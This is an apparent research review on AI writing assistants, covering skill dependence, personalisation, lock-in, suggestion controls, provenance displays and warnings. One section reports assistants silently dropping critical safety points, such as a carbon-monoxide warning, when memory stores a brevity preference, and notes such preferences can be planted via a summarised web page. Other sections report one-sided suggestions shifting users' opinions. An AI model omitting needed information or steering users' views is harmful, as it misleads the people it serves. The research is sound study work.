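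In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of these problems, compared with 74% of the control group. Much of that gap may come from how the team excluded people who could not do basic fractions. Participants had to get three of the first 12 problems right, which was easy for those using GPT-5. This rule removed 43 of 163 people from the control group but only 6 of 191 from the AI group, so more of the weakest participants remained in the AI group. The second experiment instead screened participants with a test before anyone had access to AI. Among the 585 people who remained, the gap shrank to 6 points (71% compared with 77%), and the AI group no longer skipped significantly more problems.

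Most of the harm was among people who said they mainly asked the AI for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and scored 11 points lower than on their own pretest, while the control group's score hardly changed. Liu and colleagues warn that this comparison may not be causal. In their data, the 37 people who had the AI but reported not using it solved 89%, well above the control group, although both groups had worked without help. Those who ignored the AI must have differed in some way that the easy pretest did not measure, and the same could be true of those who relied on it.

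Experiments that randomly assign how people use AI avoid this problem. Contractor and Reyes identified six in which researchers discouraged some learners from simply collecting answers, for example by giving them a tutor that withholds answers. In four of the six, those learners did better on later tests. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) varied the cost of asking for help with logic puzzles. People asked more often when the cost was lower, and those who did more of the reasoning themselves improved more.

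An assistant that imitates Ana's style gives her answers rather than explanations, and getting them takes little effort because she has little to specify or correct. If the results for fractions and puzzles carry over to emails, she would get less practice with it than with a generic assistant whose drafts she had to keep rewriting. A little less practice may not matter for an adult who has written thousands of emails, but a student still learning to write has more to lose.

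Finished examples can also teach, however. In *Learning not cheating*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) had people practise writing cover letters. Laypeople predicted that people would learn less by practising with an AI tool than without one, but Lira and colleagues conclude that AI can help people build the skill. They suggest that it helps by showing people good, timely examples of what they are trying to write. An assistant that copies the user's present style may be less helpful for learning in this way, because it gives users fewer examples of anything they do not already do.

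Experience may also matter. According to Contractor and Reyes, Autor and colleagues found that senior patent lawyers did better unaided work after using an AI drafting assistant, but junior ones did not. University of Minnesota Law School's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* describes law students who used AI to pull together legal materials and then wrote a better analysis without it. The researchers think the early help gave them a stronger foundation. If so, the students might not have done any better on a new case without that early help.

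All of these experiments were short. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes two studies of longer use. Rani and colleagues followed people who discussed questions with an AI over four weeks. Their accuracy before receiving help did not measurably improve, and their accuracy on new questions straight after using the AI fell from week to week. The study had no comparison group without AI, so boredom could explain these results as well as dependence does. In the other, doctors who had begun using AI during colonoscopies found growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before AI was introduced. Research on writing lacks this kind of comparison between unaided performance before AI and after months of using it at work. However, AI use was not randomly assigned, and other things may have changed in the meantime.

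### Confidence without the assistant

People can also depend on AI because they feel unable to write alone, however well they would actually write. In *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-efficacy*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked Korean undergraduates to write two essays in one session and rate their own writing from 0 to 100 after each. Some used ChatGPT for ideas, some for sentences, some for both and some not at all. Students who used it for both gave an average rating of 82, compared with 62 for those who did not use it. However, Song and colleagues excluded 8 of their 21 participants, and only two of the remaining 13 wrote without AI. One of those two was used to writing with AI, reported great difficulty without it and gave very low ratings. This may be what dependence feels like, but the evidence comes from one person, and nobody measured the students'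 confidence beforehand.

The five students who used ChatGPT only for sentences all rated themselves lower after the second essay than after the first, by 5.7 points on average. Song and colleagues suspect that seeing a polished version of their own draft made the students think less of it. If they are right, an assistant that imitates the student's style could make the comparison more painful, because its sentences would look like ones the student could have written, or less painful, because the student would take credit for them. They did not test either possibility, and five students could also have become less confident because they were tired.

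Students with full help were rating their ability to produce an essay with ChatGPT, so their high ratings may not reflect confidence in writing without it, as Song and colleagues point out. *The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing*, a 2025 paper on students' writing, found that those who wrote well with AI also tended to write well just after losing it. However, Wu and colleagues found that scores with AI led to overestimates of how people would do alone. Good results with an assistant may therefore help identify the better writers, but they are a poor measure of how well those writers do unaided.

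People can also overestimate what they would lose without AI. Contractor and Reyes asked students who had not been allowed to use AI how much it would have raised their score on the later test. They guessed 25.5 percentage points, while students who had been allowed to use it guessed 3.0. The measured effect was 3.9. A writer who overestimates an assistant's contribution this much may feel helpless without it, even if their own work would be nearly as good.

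### Handing over personal writing

In April 2023, the freelance marketplace Freelancer.com introduced an AI tool that writes cover letters to fit the employer's job description, rather than to sound like the applicant. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that 64.6% of eligible users tried it at least once, and that 16.8% of all cover letters on the site involved it. Many people will evidently let AI write about them when a job may depend on it, but most letters on the site were written without the tool.

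Such counts measure reliance but cannot establish dependence. Counting requests across millions of private chats, in which people ask an assistant to write an apology or advise them on whether to leave a partner, would have the same limitation, because a chat log doesn't show what the person could have managed alone. An unplanned outage would be more informative, because researchers could compare the number and quality of applications sent that day by regular users and by people who had never used the tool.

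Freelancers may also be unable to stop using the tool, even if their own writing is as good as ever. The tool made letters fit the advertised job better and may have brought more replies from employers. If everyone else's letters improve, a freelancer who gives it up is worse off.

### Speaking with a personalised model

Dependence on a communication aid can increase a person's autonomy. Tobias Weinberg communicates by typing on his phone and has relied on such aids for over a decade. Typing lets him say what he wants to say, and without it he would lose most of his part in a conversation.

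Over three months, he accepted suggestions from the personalised model added to that aid in only 2.3% of his messages, so his reliance on AI text was light overall, but it was heavy at particular moments. The model was useful when he had a familiar explanation to give and some reason to give it well. On a visit to a technology company's research lab, he accepted nine suggestions in full, totalling 74 words. While explaining his research to a new acquaintance in a mixture of Spanish and English, he typed 8 words of a 25-word message and the model supplied the rest. At an airport, by contrast, he rejected all 130 suggestions in about two hours.

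People who type more slowly could benefit more from relying heavily on generated text. Weinberg and colleagues cite typical speeds of 12 to 18 words a minute for users of communication aids and 125 to 185 for speech. At 15 words a minute, a 30-word answer takes two minutes, and by then the conversation has often moved on. If a model could supply 20 of those words correctly, the answer would take about 40 seconds plus the time to check it. The user would write only a third of the text but would take part in a discussion they would otherwise have missed.

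This extends autonomy only if the user can easily refuse suggestions. Weinberg could ignore a suggestion by continuing to type, or accept only its first few words. His team notes that for people with limited movement, correcting a suggestion often takes far more effort than accepting it. The people who could gain most from heavy reliance may therefore find it hardest to reject a sentence that is nearly right.

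A model that supplied most of Weinberg's words would also make him sound more polite than he is. He avoided swearing and dark jokes while the app was recording his messages, and once went back to his old notes app to complain about a neighbour. The team then filtered out offensive messages before training, partly because he did not trust the model to make rude jokes only when they were appropriate. Leaving such remarks to him is easy to defend while he types almost everything himself, but with heavier use of the model, this side of his personality would appear less often. He already felt that the model sometimes pulled him towards familiar phrases.

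The model needed an internet connection, and poor reception often made its suggestions unusable. On a camping trip without a signal, he switched them off. On the underground, he put off answering a question about his research until the next station, where his phone reconnected and the model could supply the explanation. He had explained this many times before, so his choice to wait shows how much he valued the help, but not that he could no longer do without it.

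Weinberg averaged 41.7 words a minute with suggestions and 31.4 without, but the speeds varied so much from message to message that the difference may have little to do with the model. In his diary he rated his control over how the app represented his voice at 3.94 out of 5. He was the study's only participant, its lead author and the app's co-designer. He decided what the model learned, rewrote its instructions and knew which questions the diary was meant to answer, so other users would probably have less control and might notice less. Unlike the essay experiments, the study has seven months of messages that its participant wrote before the model existed. If he had later typed for a few weeks with the suggestions switched off, his team could have checked whether he had become slower or started to phrase things differently.

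The app caused one problem for the user no matter how much AI text he used. People often read his screen while he typed, so they saw suggestions he had not accepted. A friend told him that since he got the app, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me."

### Dependence on one provider

A person can write well without AI and still be tied to one company. Suppose Ana has used the same assistant for five years, and it has stored details about her clients, her family and how she turns people down. If the price doubles, she may pay it because she would have to build up this information again with any other assistant. By contrast, a student who cannot begin an essay without an AI draft depends on AI but could use a draft from any company.

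Weinberg's model ran on OpenAI's servers, but he was less tied to OpenAI than Ana might be to her provider. He had collected his messages in his own app, and training the model on them cost about $120, so he could have paid for a replacement elsewhere. The replacement might not have been as good, even if trained on the same messages. His team trained or tried models from several developers before choosing GPT-4.1-mini. Gemma became less coherent after training, and Llama's answers were too generic. Ana may not have the data to train a replacement, depending on what her provider lets her export.

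None of the studies above measured this kind of dependence. Weinberg's comparison comes closest, but it consisted of one person judging a few completions. A proper measurement would have to separate the value of a profile from the quality of the model that uses it. Suppose researchers record how many minutes Ana spends correcting each draft:

| | Without her profile | With her profile, or as much of it as she can transfer |
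|---|---|---|
| Old provider | 5 | 2 |
| New provider | 4 | 3 |

In this invented example, Ana's profile saves three minutes per draft with the old provider but only one with the new, so switching reduces the profile's value by two minutes. Her drafts take only one minute longer overall, because the new provider's model is better even without her profile. Repeating the test after a month would show how quickly the new assistant catches up, and so whether the loss lasts long enough to discourage switching.

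## Control over suggestions while writing

If it is hard for Ana to leave her assistant, her control over it matters more. While she writes an email, she might control when the assistant offers help, how much text it suggests, which style the text follows and how the text is added to her draft. If help comes only when she asks, she has a chance to work out what she thinks before she reads a suggestion. Short suggestions let her choose and order the points herself. If she can see and edit the assistant's description of her style, she can correct mistakes in it. A separate step before text is added to the email gives her a reason to read the text first.

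An assistant can offer one of these controls without the others. For example, Ana might choose when to get a draft but receive 200 words in a voice she cannot adjust. Most experiments change several of these controls at once. The best evidence is on suggestion length.

### When the assistant offers help

Zhang and colleagues recommend giving help only on request, because unsolicited suggestions can make writers feel managed. But everyone who got help in their experiment had asked for it, so the experiment cannot show that automatic suggestions would have been worse. Interviews by Bhat and colleagues provide a better argument for waiting until writers ask, because people often judged automatic suggestions instead of working out their own view. Writers who have to request help are more likely to have had a thought of their own first, but they also have to notice that they need help and sometimes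 know what to ask for.

Yoshida, Tateno and colleagues (2026), in *AToM CoWriter*, compared requested and automatic suggestions with 11 engineers, who each wrote two short stories. For one story, they had to type requests into a chat. For the other, they could still use the chat, but the software also monitored their typing and prepared suggestions after 20 seconds of inactivity or when they pressed a button. Participants found the second version better for expressing themselves, and their ratings of control, ownership and workload did not differ significantly. Some still disliked it. One called it "meddlesome", and another felt that unrequested story ideas invaded their territory. With 11 people, the experiment could have missed a sizeable loss of control. It also cannot separate the effect of removing the work of writing a prompt from the effect of removing the choice of when to get suggestions,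 because the automatic version did both.

Yoshida and colleagues suggest that unrequested suggestions may be easier to reject, because the writer has put no effort into getting them. They did not test this, but it is a serious objection to the usual advice. A writer who has spent five minutes explaining what she wants may keep a mediocre draft to avoid wasting that effort.

*Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (Zhang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes an editor that let users control when suggestions appeared. For a week, 16 employees of a large software company used the editor, in which they could create "partners", such as one that suggests evidence. They chose which events could trigger each partner and described in words when its help would be relevant, for example when a claim lacks support. When both conditions were met, a small tag appeared beside the text and faded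 after 15 seconds unless the writer clicked it. Clicking the tag revealed a question, and another button had the AI write or revise the text. The tags appeared 1,100 times, about once per minute of writing.

| Event that triggered the offer | Offers | Ignored | Question read, no AI text requested | AI text requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in typing | 660 | 64% | 23% | 12% |
| End of a sentence | 295 | 56% | 15% | 29% |
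| Selecting text | 145 | 35% | 10% | 54% |

Selecting a passage is close to asking for help with it, whereas a pause may only mean that the writer is thinking. The figures therefore suggest that people use more AI text when they choose when it appears. However, these events were not randomly assigned, and someone who selects a clumsy sentence probably already wants to change it. Writers kept AI text 84% of the time once they had asked for it.

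### Sentences or questions

An assistant can also help by asking questions instead of suggesting text. Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Supporting Without Taking Over*, a study of 401 people, most of them recruited through Prolific. Participants spent at least 15 minutes writing either a thank-you letter or a private reflection on what they were grateful for. Half had a co-writing assistant, which showed a continuation in faded text after a pause of about one second. The others had what the researchers call scaffolding. When they stopped typing for 20 seconds or clicked a button, GPT-4o asked a question in a side panel, such as how a friendship had enhanced the writer's hobby.

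Participants rated co-writing above scaffolding for user experience and ease of use, and their positive feelings increased more with co-writing. The study had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether either assistant added to the benefits of writing about gratitude. Participants reported more ownership with scaffolding on a slider between "me" and "AI", where the type of assistance explained about 2% of the variation in answers. The two types did not differ significantly on a separate ownership scale or on three measures of control and leadership. Even the slider result may be weak evidence about autonomy. The scaffolding assistant wrote none of the text, so people had good reason to give it less credit.

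Writers using the co-writing assistant accepted on average 12% of suggestions for letters and 18% for reflections. Those who accepted more felt less ownership of the text, as rated on a slider (correlation −0.43), and less control (−0.24). But acceptance was not significantly correlated with how well people thought the text expressed what they had meant (−0.07). Some may have handed over part of the writing and still said what they wanted to say. Or those who accepted most may have started with less definite intentions, which the text could match more easily.

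These acceptance rates are low partly because the suggestions appeared automatically. Bui and colleagues cite CoAuthor, an earlier collection of writing sessions in which people accepted 72% of the suggestions they requested. The tasks and models also differed, but the size of the gap suggests that acceptance rates should not be compared across designs.

A simple calculation shows when an automatic suggestion is worth its interruption. Let p be the chance that the writer uses it, b the seconds saved if they do, and c the seconds lost if they do not. Showing it saves time on average if pb is greater than (1 − p)c, which means:

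p > c ÷ (b + c)

If a useful suggestion saves 10 seconds and a useless one wastes 2, the threshold is 2 ÷ 12, or about 17%, close to the rates for gratitude writing. A tag that is easy to ignore lowers c, which may be why users of the "partners" tolerated so many tags they never opened. The formula counts only time, but one participant in the gratitude study said that even suggestions they rejected kept them from getting stuck.

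About a fifth of participants in each group volunteered in their comments that the help was optional or left them in control. Complaints about interruption were more common with co-writing (13%) than with scaffolding (6%), and 7% of those who commented, about 26 people, asked for control over when the AI appears. More may have wanted this, since participants weren't asked about it directly. One person in the scaffolding group wanted the help to stay hidden until they clicked a button. They already had such a button but couldn't stop the automatic questions. Another found that reading a question counted as a pause, which triggered the next question, until "it would snowball". An on-demand button therefore gives users little control over timing unless they can also switch off automatic help.

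### How much text it offers

The clearest evidence on suggestion length comes from *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration* (Dhillon, Molaei et al., 2024). Its 131 participants each wrote three argumentative essays of at least 250 words: one without suggestions, one with suggestions of about a sentence and one with suggestions of up to a paragraph. In both assisted conditions, writers pressed Tab to get up to five suggestions from GPT-3 and chose one or none, so the timing and method of insertion were the same.

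| Difference from writing alone | Sentence suggestions | Paragraph suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership (1–20) | −3.66 | −5.65 |
| Satisfaction with the text (1–20) | −2.14 | −1.89 |
| Perceived influence of the AI (1–20) | +5.07 | +5.91 |
| Quality, rated by others (1–7) | −0.29 | +0.18 |

Longer suggestions lowered writers' sense of ownership by about two points more than shorter ones did. Dhillon and colleagues compared each length with writing alone rather than with the other length, but the difference is nearly four times the standard error of either estimate, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in perceived influence is much less certain. Limiting suggestion length may therefore protect writers' sense of ownership without much reducing the AI's influence on them.

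Paragraph suggestions also made writing faster and improved the essays, mainly for people who did not write regularly. Practice may explain part of the improvement, because 78 of the 131 writers got paragraph suggestions straight after using a similar tool, sentence suggestions. The other 53 got paragraph suggestions first.

The study did not measure acceptance or control, but Fu and Jakesch (2023) did ask about agency in *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication*. They had 120 people act as legislators' staff and answer emails from the public. Those who got whole-message drafts mostly edited them, finished faster and were more satisfied, and other people found their replies more helpful. Those who got single sentences kept a greater sense of agency but took longer, because they had to plan the reply and decide when to use a suggestion.

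That planning is a large part of what a writer loses with a full draft. If the assistant suggests Ana's reply to Tom one sentence at a time, she decides whether to give a reason and whether to mention next year. In a complete draft those decisions are already made, and they stand unless she changes them. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) found that people's answers resembled the AI's more after seeing a finished answer than after seeing an outline.

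The AI did not imitate the writer's style in any of these experiments. Imitation might reduce the loss of ownership that writers feel with a long draft, since the text would sound familiar, but the AI would still do the planning. An experiment could test this by varying draft length and imitation separately and recording which points writers had intended to make before they saw a draft.

### Correcting a learned style

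*GhostWriter* (Yeh, Ramos and colleagues, 2024) is an early editor that lets users inspect and correct the style it has learned. After every 100 new characters, a language model analyses the document's tone, voice, word choice, sentence structure and paragraph structure. Users can read the description and edit it like any other text, lock it or return to an earlier version. They can also highlight a passage, mark it as liked or disliked and explain why. The software summarises these marks and uses them to guide later text.

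Marking examples lets users correct habits they would not have thought to describe in an instruction. GhostWriter analyses the whole document, including any AI text the user has inserted, but locking the description stops it from learning from its own output.

The 18 participants worked at a large technology company in jobs that involved writing. In one session they edited a post about Seattle to match a travel blog, and in the other they wrote a story in the style of a sample they had brought. On average, they marked 3.8 passages as liked and 2.8 as disliked per task. The style description changed an average of 6.7 times per task, and about half of those changes were automatic. Participants made the rest by editing the description (1.9) or requesting an update (1.5). They requested updates much more often in the first half of a task than in the second, which suggests that they did most of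 their teaching early on.

Participants gave an average of 4.00 out of 5 for feeling in control and 4.17 for the statement that the system was learning from them. Ownership was lower, at 3.44. Yeh and colleagues' study explored how people would use the editor. It had no comparison group, so the high rating for control could come from the style controls, the ordinary buttons for inserting and deleting text, or the editor's novelty. The ratings also measure only perceived control, so participants could have felt in control even if their marks barely changed the next draft.

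Researchers could measure effective control by generating two versions of a passage, one that uses the person's marks and one that ignores them, and asking the person to choose without knowing which is which. If people chose the version that used their marks only half the time, the marks would have had no useful effect. Comparing these people with a separate group without style controls would show whether the controls change how people write or how much AI text they keep.

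The tasks also limit the conclusions, because one used a client's style and the other allowed a writing sample by someone else. GhostWriter therefore provides evidence that people will use such tools to steer towards a chosen style, but little evidence about whether the tools help them keep their own.

Some participants also misunderstood the controls. Four were unsure how the style description differed from the "context" page, which held facts such as the characters in a story. One expected a change of style to update the existing text, but GhostWriter rewrites existing text only when the user asks. This protects the user's draft, but can make the style setting seem not to have worked.

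### How the text enters the draft

In most of these editors, one key or click inserts a whole suggestion. This is convenient, but the writer has to accept or reject the suggestion as a whole. Eleven of the 18 GhostWriter users wanted finer control over generated text, and one wished they could accept only parts of it. Weinberg's app let him accept just the first few words of a suggestion.

Joshi and Vogel cite research by Lehmann and colleagues in which people felt more ownership when they worked suggestions into a text by hand than when the software inserted them. In the postcard experiment by Draxler and colleagues, editing a draft increased perceived control but did not measurably increase ownership. Working suggestions in by hand may increase ownership because the writer has to find a place for every sentence, whereas someone editing a finished draft can leave most of it unchanged. Neither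 result shows that inserting text by hand or editing a draft leads people to reject more of the sentences they would regret using.

Designers can also require more from the user before any text appears. When Joshi and Vogel made short prompts tedious to submit, the median similarity in meaning between stories and prompts rose from 0.28 to about 0.37. This suggests that more of what people asked for reached the finished story. But many people put up with the tedium instead of writing more. With the delay, 15 of the 29 participants held down the button to submit a short prompt unchanged, and 11 used the slider to do the same. With either device, median effort rose from 4 to 20 on a 0–100 scale, and frustration rose but stayed low.

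### When control becomes a task

Controls also take time to use. *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech* (2026) tested a browser assistant for writing replies to hateful posts. Nine of the ten participants took longer with it, and the average time rose from 2.5 to 3.9 minutes. Other participants rated the assisted replies higher on all five measures, so the extra time may have been worthwhile. The study did not test the controls separately, and participants probably used some of the extra time to read suggestions.

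Users tend to neglect controls that take them away from the text. GhostWriter users opened the main style page about five times per task, but the history of earlier styles only about once. After marking a passage, they looked at their list of likes and dislikes only 17% of the time. One user said they lacked the patience to go through all these pages. Others found it hard to describe a style in words, and some wanted menus or ready-made styles, which are quicker to use but offer less choice.

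Whether teaching an assistant is worth the time depends on how often the user will need what it has learned. If Ana spends 20 minutes correcting her style description and saves 30 seconds on each email, she recovers the time after 40 emails. For a single wedding speech, she would do better to edit the draft. Users in the study by Zhang, Davis and colleagues created 54 partners and used 35 of them in only one session, although a typical session produced just 390 words. More input also does not guarantee more control. In the experiment by Qin and colleagues, writers who had to highlight material for the AI relied on it more and felt less autonomous.

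Setting up an assistant can still be useful. Some participants decided which partners they needed by picturing the finished piece and asking what expertise it would take, and others by thinking about where they usually got stuck. They were planning the text, the part of writing that the academics interviewed by Reza and colleagues most wanted to do themselves. Spending an hour describing one's own tone of voice is harder to justify in this way, unless the writer learns something from it.

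## Whether showing the AI's influence helps

If few people will spend time adjusting an assistant, it might be enough for the assistant to show its influence and let them judge the text for themselves. Ana could learn three separate things about the email in which she turns down Tom's invitation:

- that the assistant personalised the draft
- which stored information shaped it, such as a note that she will be in Lisbon on Thursday
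- how much of the email she finally sent came from the AI.

A user can know one of these things without knowing the others. Ana may know that the draft is personalised but not that it relies on a trip she has cancelled. If she sees the note about Lisbon, she still can't tell how much of the finished email the AI wrote. A display that marks 80% of the words as the AI's doesn't show whether the reason given for declining came from her inbox or was the model's guess. And if she reads a suggestion about Lisbon and types the same excuse herself, the display may show no AI text, even though the content came from her memory settings.

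### Tracing a sentence to a stored memory

People interviewed for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) wanted to see how memory influences an assistant's responses. According to *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026), current systems show what they have stored but not how each memory affects a response. A list of the memories sent to the model would not show this, because most of them may have had no effect.

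Records of past answers may not show how much credit each memory deserves either. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* proves that answer scores cannot determine this if the system retrieves the same number of memories every time. Suppose every answer uses four memories, and its score is a baseline plus the value of each memory used. Adding one point to each memory's value and subtracting four from the baseline leaves every predicted score unchanged, so the records fit both versions equally well. Telling them apart would require the system to sometimes answer with fewer memories, or none.

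*ConMem* (2026) includes an audit of how a single memory affects an answer. The auditor compares two answers to the same request, one written with the memory and one without it, and decides whether the memory materially changed the answer. If it did, the auditor classes the change as useful, unnecessary or risky. A change is risky if the assistant misattributed the memory, applied it too broadly or used it in a way that invades privacy.

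Even this test can mislead when memories overlap. Suppose Ana's assistant has stored both "in Lisbon on Thursday" and "sister's wedding in Lisbon on Thursday". Removing just one note leaves the excuse in the draft, so neither would appear to matter. Only removing both would show where the excuse came from. Testing every combination of 20 memories would take more than a million drafts, so an assistant that labels its sources in everyday use will have to approximate.

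### Measuring how much came from the AI

An editor can record where words came from as they enter the text. *Who Asked for This?* (2026) describes one commercial tool, Grammarly Authorship, which distinguishes typed, pasted and AI-assisted text and can replay the writing session. Zhang and colleagues' editor showed where a suggestion came from while the writer decided whether to accept it, but the finished document did not include this information.

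Like a reliance score, such a log misses ideas that people take from the AI and type themselves. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent tried to detect these by measuring how closely people's texts resembled an AI suggestion. They had 47 people read O. Henry's short story "After Twenty Years", in which a man waits for an old friend. Participants judged whether the man was wise to wait and rewrote the final scene from the friend's point of view. Each person had an AI suggestion for only one of these tasks, either a complete answer for the judgement or an outline for the scene.

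Welzel and Vincent compared every text with the suggestion for that task. As a baseline, they used the texts by people who had never seen the suggestion.

| Kind of similarity to the suggestion | Without AI | With AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words: share of all the different words that appear in both texts | 0.093 | 0.108 | 0.050 |
| Structure: words together with their grammatical roles | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.029 |
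| Meaning: numerical representations of content | 0.642 | 0.676 | 0.086 |
| Sentiment: positive, negative or neutral sentences | 0.040 | 0.092 | 0.004 |

The differences are small. If two texts each contain 100 distinct words, the rise from 0.093 to 0.108 means that they share 19 or 20 words instead of 17. Welzel and Vincent call their tests exploratory, and because they tested four related measures, the weaker results could easily be due to chance.

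Most of the increase came from the task with the complete answer, where words, structure and sentiment all moved towards the suggestion, while only sentiment did in the task with the outline. The tasks also involved different types of writing, so the experiment cannot show whether this difference came from the form of help or the type of writing.

People's reports about the suggestions do not match these scores. Of the 23 people who received the outline, 22 reported using it, compared with 15 of the 24 who received the complete answer. The outline seems to have influenced nearly everyone, but mostly in ways that the measures did not detect. If someone follows a five-step plan for a scene but writes every sentence herself, her text will share few words with the plan. Across both tasks, people who used a suggestion mentioned direction (22 of 37) more often than wording (10 of 37), and 28 of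 the 47 people thought they would have answered differently without the suggestion.

Welzel and Vincent then built an editor in which users paste any AI output they consult, and bars beside the draft show how similar it is to that output as they write. Four university students tried it, thinking aloud as they wrote three paragraphs on a topic of their choice. One saw a bar jump after pasting in some text. Another tried to push the bars down, and a third concluded from them that "I could rely more on it". The fourth had expected the score for structure to be higher and found the display reassuring.

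The display worked in these four sessions, and students could make some sense of it. Nobody wrote without it for comparison, so the sessions do not show whether it changes how much people take from an AI. Students may also try to lower the bars, as one did. Replacing words with synonyms lowers the score for shared words, but the argument may still be the AI's.

Style imitation would make the scores harder to interpret. If an assistant has learned that Ana writes "can't do Thursday, sorry!", its suggestion will resemble what she would have typed anyway. A high score could then mean either that she copied the suggestion or that the assistant had imitated her style. Welzel and Vincent's baseline would help here too. Researchers could measure how similar people's unassisted emails are to drafts they never saw, and show users only the similarity above that level.

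### Influence that leaves no words behind

Both kinds of display depend on what is in the text, but personalisation can also affect what is left out. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested whether a stored preference leads assistants to omit information that people need. The test used 100 everyday questions on topics such as health, money and safety, each with a few facts about the user and two or three critical points that a good answer should include. Cahyono changed only what the assistant remembered about the user, and two other language models checked which points were missing.

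In one condition, the memory also included the line "Prefers short, simple answers", and all five models left out critical points more often. Between 78% and 96% of the answers that left out a critical point gave the user no sign that anything was missing.

Cahyono also tried two remedies in a harder condition, in which the memory described the user as anxious about detail and fond of brevity, and the user asked the assistant to keep it simple. The first was an instruction not to leave out anything important and to say in one line if details were missing. In the second, the model listed the points the user had to know without seeing the preferences, then wrote a short answer that had to include those points.

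| Answers missing a critical point | No preference | Prefers short answers | Harder condition, no remedy | With instruction | With two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% | 68% | 58% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% | 47% | 31% | 19% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% | 37% | 26% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% | 23% | 13% | 10% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% | 26% | 26% | 17% |

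With the instruction, only 2% to 8% of answers had a gap that the user could not have known about, down from 18% to 54%. But the answers still left out most of the missing points, so users learned that there was more to know but not what it was. The two-step method restored more of the content but required one extra request to the model.

One user with an attached garage asked where to put a petrol generator to keep it dry. Without a stored preference, Gemini wrote 333 words and began by warning against running it indoors or in the garage, because of carbon monoxide. With a stored preference for short answers, it answered in 23 words that the generator should be at least 20 feet from the house. When the memory also contained a preference for no warnings, it answered only "Under an eave or awning." Such a preference can enter the memory from a web page that the user asks the assistant to summarise.

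Short answers need not be dangerous, but they usually contain less. When Cahyono compared answers of the same length, a stored preference or trait raised the share of answers with a gap by only 3 percentage points, compared with 14 points overall. Stored preferences also led some models to decide for users. On 20 questions that depended on the user's priorities, such as whether to take a train or a plane, Gemini picked an option without explaining the trade-off in 38% of answers when a preference for brevity was stored, and in none when it was not.

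It is unclear how much harm the omissions would do. A language model playing the user made harmful or uninformed plans about as often with the short-answer preference (22%) as without it (20%), probably because it could supply the missing information from its own knowledge. No human readers took part. The models were inexpensive, and the two judging models often disagreed about whether an answer indicated an omission, though Cahyono counted an omission as silent only when neither model found any indication of it.

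The same thing could happen in writing. Suppose Ana has told her assistant that she likes short emails, and it drafts a quote for a client without mentioning that the price excludes a second round of corrections. A "personalised" label would not alert her to the omission. The note "prefers short emails" would look harmless in a list of memories, and highlighting the AI-written words would not reveal a missing sentence. She would need to see the draft the assistant would have written without the preference, or at least a list of what it cut.

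### Whether warned users resist

Labels and warnings rest on the assumption that people who know about an influence can protect themselves from it. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reported the original social media experiment, in which one-sided suggestions also shifted writers' opinions. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues, some of whom had worked on that experiment, then tested whether warnings help.

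Their participants wrote about contested issues such as the death penalty while an assistant offered one-sided suggestions. Asia Business Daily's *AI Editing Changes Thinking Too... Warnings About Biased Writing Prove Ineffective* gives the number of participants as 2,582. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that the researchers warned people about the bias before or after they wrote, and that "nothing helped", in Naaman's words. Opinions still moved towards the AI's position, even among people who used none of its text. A display of AI words would have shown zero for those people.

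The suggestions also changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. The researchers attribute this to people in effect writing the biased view themselves. Bhat and colleagues similarly argue that rewording a suggestion embeds the AI's framing in the writer's own tone. But this cannot be the whole explanation if opinions also shifted among people who accepted none of the suggestions. Just reading the suggestions may change which considerations come to mind, and a warning does not bring back the ones the writer would otherwise have thought of.

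A warning might still work better if it is about the text rather than the writer's opinions. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 people in Britain to write paragraphs on political proposals and then edit an AI version until it reflected their view. They edited the AI version only 23% of the time, and preferred it to their own paragraph 63% of the time. The AI versions made writers seem more confident and more extreme to readers who did not know about the AI. Most writers had said they did not want to seem more extreme.

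The researchers repeated the task with 669 new writers, most of whom had to acknowledge a pop-up before editing and again before choosing a version. Some read that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, some that it tends to make writing clearer, and some read both. None of the pop-ups reliably changed how often people edited the AI's paragraph or preferred it. With only about 170 writers in each group, the experiment could have missed a rise of a few percentage points in editing. The pop-ups also described a general tendency without showing which sentence made a writer sound more extreme, so a writer could believe the warning and still think the paragraph in front of her was fine.

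Röttger and colleagues had more success when they changed the assistant to write several versions and select the one whose apparent extremity was predicted to be closest to the writer's own. This reduced the distortion from 7.4 to 3.4 points on a 100-point scale. But people preferred the AI's version 49% of the time, compared with 59% without the change, perhaps partly because the change also made them seem less confident and clear.

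Disclosing personalisation itself has had little effect in advertising. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) showed people political adverts that matched their personality. Half the adverts came with a pop-up, which in its final version said the advert seemed to be "written in a style tailored to appeal to you". Across three studies with 666, 432 and 669 participants, the pop-up lowered persuasiveness ratings by 0.03 to 0.06 points on a five-point scale.

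Carrella and colleagues call this practically no effect, but their test was lenient. It treated any change of less than 0.126 points as negligible, while the whole advantage of matched adverts was only 0.15 to 0.22 points. A pop-up could therefore have removed more than half of the advantage and still counted as having no practical effect. Their estimates suggest it removed between a tenth and a third. The researchers also suggest that some people may have taken the warning as confirmation that the advert suited them. A "written in your style" label could similarly work as a recommendation, especially for someone who had uploaded samples to get that style.

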